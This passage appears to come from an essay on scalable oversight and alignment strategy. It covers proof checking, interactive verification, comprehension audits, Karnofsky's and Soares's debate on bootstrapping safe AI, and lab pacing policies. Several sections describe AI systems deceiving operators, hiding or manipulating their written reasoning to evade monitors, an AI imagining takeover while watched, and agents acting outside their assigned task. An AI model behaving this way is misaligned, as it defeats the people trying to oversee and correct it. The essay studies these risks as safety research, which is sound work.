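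Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, plus 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people could know the steps were valid even though no mathematician had gone through the proof by hand when it came out. People still had to check that the theorem written in Lean was the one they meant, with no extra assumptions or altered definitions, but that part of the code is small and written in terms mathematicians already understand.

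The capability gap hardly matters with this kind of check, because an invalid step won't pass even if the proof's author is far more capable than the reader and is trying to deceive them. The proof can also be too strange for people to follow, as long as they can understand the statement it proves.

Safety researchers can't do the same, because nobody has an exact statement of "this system is safe". To prove that an AI system will never take control away from people, they would have to define control and describe the world in enough detail to work out what the system's actions would lead to. A mistake in either could leave them with a valid proof of the wrong thing. They would also have to write the statement in human concepts, so it would probably miss a danger that depended on something like glooble.

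Proofs could still help with narrower claims, for example that the software confining an AI system lacks a certain kind of bug. But such a proof would not protect against persuasion by the AI.

### Checking by asking questions

Zhang and colleagues study how a person can check an AI model's claim without a complete formal proof. The person asks the model for details and checks them, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it only after enough checks pass. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a limit chosen in advance, however capable the model is and however it adapts its answers.

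The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says, and the person must have a known minimum chance of doing the check correctly. A true claim has a good chance of being accepted only if the model also answers well enough and the person has time to finish.

Some mathematical claims fit these conditions. Suppose a model outputs a table $C$ as the product of two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$. A person can check this without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work. If $C$ is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. Five such checks, done correctly, let a wrong answer through at most once in 32 tries. A more capable model is no better at getting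 a wrong $C$ past the check, because it has to commit to $C$ before the person picks $r$.

Zhang and colleagues also give a much less favorable example. A conference organizer checks whether a schedule meets 100 requirements by drawing one requirement at random each time. If the schedule breaks just one, each draw has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organizer also does each check correctly only 90% of the time, the chance of catching the problem falls to 0.9% per check. The organizer then needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, since $0.991^{332}$ is just under 0.05. Going through the whole list twice would work better. Random checks save a lot of work only when a single check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the claim. A long plan with one dangerous step looks more like the schedule than the multiplication, because a random check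 would probably miss that step.

Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover contested judgments, or claims about how a program behaves on every input. A claim that an AI system is safe could easily be both.

They have not tested the method on people. They reported simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but without the checks that the guarantee requires. In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a reason to trust an answer. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same exam, but Gemini still accepted 37% of the wrong answers, along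 with 73% of the correct ones.

### Too much to read

People may stop checking AI systems' work well before they become unable to understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of output is likely to overwhelm oversight first. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code only about one model generation earlier.

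To look for the same trend in public data, Bodkin and colleagues analyzed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers left per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled, rising 183%. These figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but they suggest that the total number of comments changed fairly little. Reviewers may have been spreading about the same amount of attention over far more code.

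Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less, since some AI-written code may need fewer corrections. Work inside the leading labs could also look quite different. Bodkin and colleagues treat the numbers as a warning sign and propose a more direct test called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. If they did not understand something important, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they did.

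The auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give them a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they would need to audit 90 for the same chance. No lab has tried the scheme yet.

Comprehension audits could also help with part of the first contact problem. If AI systems began to produce research that depended on concepts nobody could grasp, the people responsible for it would be unable to explain it, and the audit would reveal this. But those people might instead give a clear but false explanation that an AI system had taught them. The audits also don't require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behavior, so a project could pass and still produce a dangerous model.

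Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using debate or a similar scalable oversight protocol in production. But labs increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

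## Could safe human-level AI make the next, stronger AI safe?

The main reply to the first contact problem is that people may never have to judge a superintelligence themselves. If they can make roughly human-level AI safe, that AI could help them make a slightly stronger generation safe, which could then help with the next. Cotra's eight-year-old would be bad at picking a chief executive but could probably tell which ten-year-old cousin to trust. The ten-year-old could pick a thirteen-year-old, and so on until someone in the chain knew enough to choose the chief executive.

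Much of Karnofsky's optimism depends on the idea that safe human-level AI could make the next, stronger AI safe. This requires a first generation that is safe enough to do that work, and enough time between generations to do it.

### Karnofsky's three hopes

In his follow-up post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes three ways people might get safe AI in the first place, one of which is digital neuroscience. With what he calls "basic mind-reading", researchers could tell whether a system was deceiving them or pursuing an unintended goal, even if they couldn't fix it. With more advanced methods, they could trace how the goal arose and remove it, or edit the network directly. In 2022 he gave basic mind-reading about a 50% chance if world-changing AI was less than ten years away.

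Another hope is to use AI whose limits make it safe. A system might care only about the next few hours, or know a great deal about alignment research and nothing about human psychology. Developers might train it to write the code that a particular person would write, which leaves less room for dangerous creativity than rewarding any code that achieves a goal. Karnofsky expects AI without such limits to be more powerful eventually. Limited AI could still do a lot of the research needed to make its successors safe, but it could equally do research that makes them more capable.

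The last hope is checks and balances, in which AI systems supervise each other. An AI with hidden aims that found a security hole might keep it secret for later use. Karnofsky proposes training other systems purely to find and report such holes. Those systems gain nothing by keeping quiet, especially if several are looking for the same hole. An AI trying to deceive its auditors would also have to fool another AI much like itself, which may be harder to learn than fooling people.

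All three hopes could fail if things get what Karnofsky calls "too weird, too fast". A sudden jump to superintelligence would skip the intermediate generations of AI that were supposed to help make it safe. Even if progress is gradual, the safety methods could stop working at some generation along the way. Karnofsky thinks the most likely cause of failure is a race, in which developers would have AIs capable of doing the safety research but would use them to build stronger AI instead.

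### Outnumbering the dangerous systems

In 2023 Karnofsky described a scenario he called "success without dignity", in which people handle AI badly but things turn out well anyway. He still felt pretty good about it in the 2025 80,000 Hours interview.

The scenario depends on alignment being fairly easy at roughly human level. A model that has learned from human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor wants, and a little more training might make it act that way. Deceiving the supervisor could be too difficult for a human-level system if auditors check its work. Karnofsky also thinks it plausible that alignment is extremely hard even at this level. But if it is easy, developers could run huge numbers of safe systems, far more than there would be unsafe ones of similar ability.

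This safe majority wouldn't have to keep alignment research ahead of capabilities research forever. It might find a cheap alignment method that works for AI of any strength. It might also demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments enforce strict standards, or become so good at patching security holes that people could contain even very capable AI.

In a footnote, Karnofsky concedes that some of the methods for making the first generation safe get weaker as AI advances. Debates become harder for people to referee, and more capable systems are more likely to notice when someone is testing them. Training a system on its own internal states also becomes more likely to teach it to manipulate those states. The first generation would therefore have to help find replacements before these methods failed.

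Karnofsky expects the old methods to last well past human level, though. In a privately shared document that Wiblin quoted in the 2025 interview, he imagined being an AI that wanted to take over while three other AIs watched it and someone probed its brain with modest success. He thought he would feel pretty hopeless. A sufficiently superintelligent system could get around all this, but he expected people to get lots of useful work out of AI before it reached that level.

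### How reliable would each step have to be?

The plan is demanding because every step must succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Karnofsky's, that it takes ten steps to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and each step has the same chance $p$ of producing a safe generation if the previous one was safe. The chance that all ten succeed is $p^{10}$.

| Assumption | Chance that the chain holds |
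|---|---|
| Each step is 95% reliable | 60% |
| Each step is 99% reliable | 90% |
| 95% reliable, and checkers repair four out of five failures before the next step | 90% |
| 95% reliable, and checkers repair only two out of five | 74% |
| 99% reliable at first, falling by one percentage point at each step | 57% |
| 95% reliable, but the third generation is safe and finds a lasting solution | 86% |

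Catching errors later helps a great deal. If checkers repair four out of five failures in time, a 95% reliable step is as good as a 99% reliable one without checkers. But checkers will miss errors that they would make themselves. If half of the failures they would normally repair are errors of this kind, they repair only two out of five. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike, which makes this problem worse.

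Shared errors can also improve the odds. Suppose the only danger is a single flaw that affects either every generation or none, and there is a 5% chance that it exists. The chain then has a 95% chance of holding, however long it is. But if the flaw exists, no generation is well placed to notice it.

The fifth row is closest to what worries Karnofsky. After five steps, the developers in that row would still have an 86% chance of a safe system, and their record so far would look excellent. Most of the risk comes in the later steps, where nobody has any experience. The last row shows why he isn't more pessimistic, because if developers found a lasting solution after three steps, the other seven would no longer matter.

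### Soares's objection

Soares thinks that a stronger generation could become unsafe without any of the four abilities Karnofsky imagined. In his comments on Karnofsky's draft, he asks how one might stop an AI from noticing that the Earth is round. Giving a weak system plenty of flat-earth rants is enough. But a stronger system learns trigonometry for other reasons, comes across the shadows in two Egyptian cities and works out the Earth's shape and size. Its developers can't remove trigonometry without ruining the system. They also can't catch the belief early, because the system had only some useful skills and a map of Egypt until it combined what it knew.

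Soares argues that deception works the same way. If an AI could achieve more by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about the world, and a capable system will keep coming across it. Developers can train the system to avoid the thought, or to avoid acting on it. But as the system finds more abstract ways of looking at problems, it may discover the same opportunity in a way the training didn't cover. It might have passed every earlier test without hiding anything.

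This is a problem for the chain, because alignment research depends on finding truths that others have missed, and each generation of AI is supposed to be better at that than the last.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes how Soares and Karnofsky then considered whether AI could do such research safely. They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a little extra training to act exactly like an alignment researcher called Alice. They agreed that a perfect imitation of her would be safe.

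Soares expected an imperfect model of Alice to be dangerous. To follow Alice beyond what anybody knows, the model would have to learn the general habits behind her success, such as rethinking her goals, gaining resources and removing obstacles. Human behavior contains many examples of these habits but much less evidence about why Alice doesn't do terrible things. Even someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world would usually avoid murdering people for their money, so a model could predict Alice's good behavior without learning her values. In new situations, mistakes in the useful habits would cause failures, which the model would correct, but nothing would correct the mistakes in its values.

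Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might teach a model to avoid obviously terrible actions. He also doubted that good research needs so much reflection. He could imagine an AI that did excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways.

Soares was about 85% confident that training AI to do research of this quality would be dangerous by default. Karnofsky found this possible but much less likely, at least for some kinds of training. He could imagine someone reaching about 70% confidence in Soares's view after thinking about it in far more detail than he had, but he was not that confident himself. He did consider it a plausible reason, and one new to him, that alignment could be very hard.

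Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky said Soares should reconsider if AI systems trained roughly as they were in 2023 did alignment research as good as some respectable papers of that time, while showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no such alignment research. Soares warned that they might disagree about which alignment research was good.

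### Handing alignment research to AI

Even if Soares is wrong about the danger, AI may get good at other kinds of research before it gets good at alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score a research proposal. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but the company considers this less urgent than automated alignment research and self-improving AI.

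In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls automated alignment research "a very good plan" but gives several reasons why people must keep working on the hard problems too. AI will take over the research gradually, so it may still need a lot of human help when it reaches those problems. People who haven't worked on these problems also won't know what kind of AI researcher to build or how to tell whether it is doing well.

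OpenAI's own figures are consistent with partial automation. The company said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over.

Hubinger also points out that developers must align the AI researcher before relying on it, which might require solving some of the hard problems first. Pachocki describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence. He cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This resembles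 Soares's worry in one respect, because good behavior in some settings did not carry over to others.

Pachocki also warns that a model whose thoughts seem well aligned may not stay that way. If developers keep training it on very hard objectives, it can learn to change those thoughts to suit whatever achieves the objective. Solving alignment is also a very hard objective, so training an AI to excel at it could make that AI less trustworthy.

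### Whether there will be enough time

Hubinger's remaining reason is that AI researchers may need time to solve these problems, and developers in a race may not have enough of it. The evaluation organization METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI could speed up safety research too, but much of that research is harder to specify and measure than the tasks in METR's estimate.

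Pachocki expects that progress could continue at this speed until AI systems are largely improving themselves. He also reports that one of OpenAI's main safety methods is getting weaker. The company reads the reasoning that its models write out while working on a problem, and avoids training on it so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models increasingly mix this reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that can also see inside the network. For now, its weakening is a real example of the kind of decline that Karnofsky predicted in his footnote.

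OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Pachocki wants to combine this with slowing down where necessary. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. The one strong argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

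Karnofsky would also like the world to move more slowly, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he argued against Anthropic dropping out of the race on its own. He said that too many of its competitors don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that they would welcome the news. He rated humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10, though he still thought a good outcome was more likely than not.

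He later led the development of a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24. The old policy implied that the company would pause alone if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. The new one turned the most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes the company's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause.

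Karnofsky wrote at the time that a pause by Anthropic alone might someday be the best option, but that the company shouldn't commit to one in advance. He also returned to the first contact problem, though not by name, writing that some key risks might appear only once AI was highly advanced, which would make them hard to study beforehand. He thought AI might speed up safety research enough to solve this, but he also saw a real chance that developers would end up making an educated guess about the danger.

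Karnofsky has a large financial interest in these questions. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin put Karnofsky's family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky said that he doesn't care about the money, but the concern is legitimate and people shouldn't simply trust him.

Nine months after the policy change, Anthropic did slow down a little without waiting for its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

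The day before, CA23 (2026) had argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic was racing to build the most capable AI it could control, and that it planned to pause at that point and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month, whereas Karnofsky's hopes for a huge amount of safety research assumed at least a few months with human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is probably partly because the company's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic can still use the six weeks to improve its safety measures before the training run starts. But if longer delays worked at the same rate, it would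 have to hold back its training runs for more than a year to postpone dangerous capabilities by a month.
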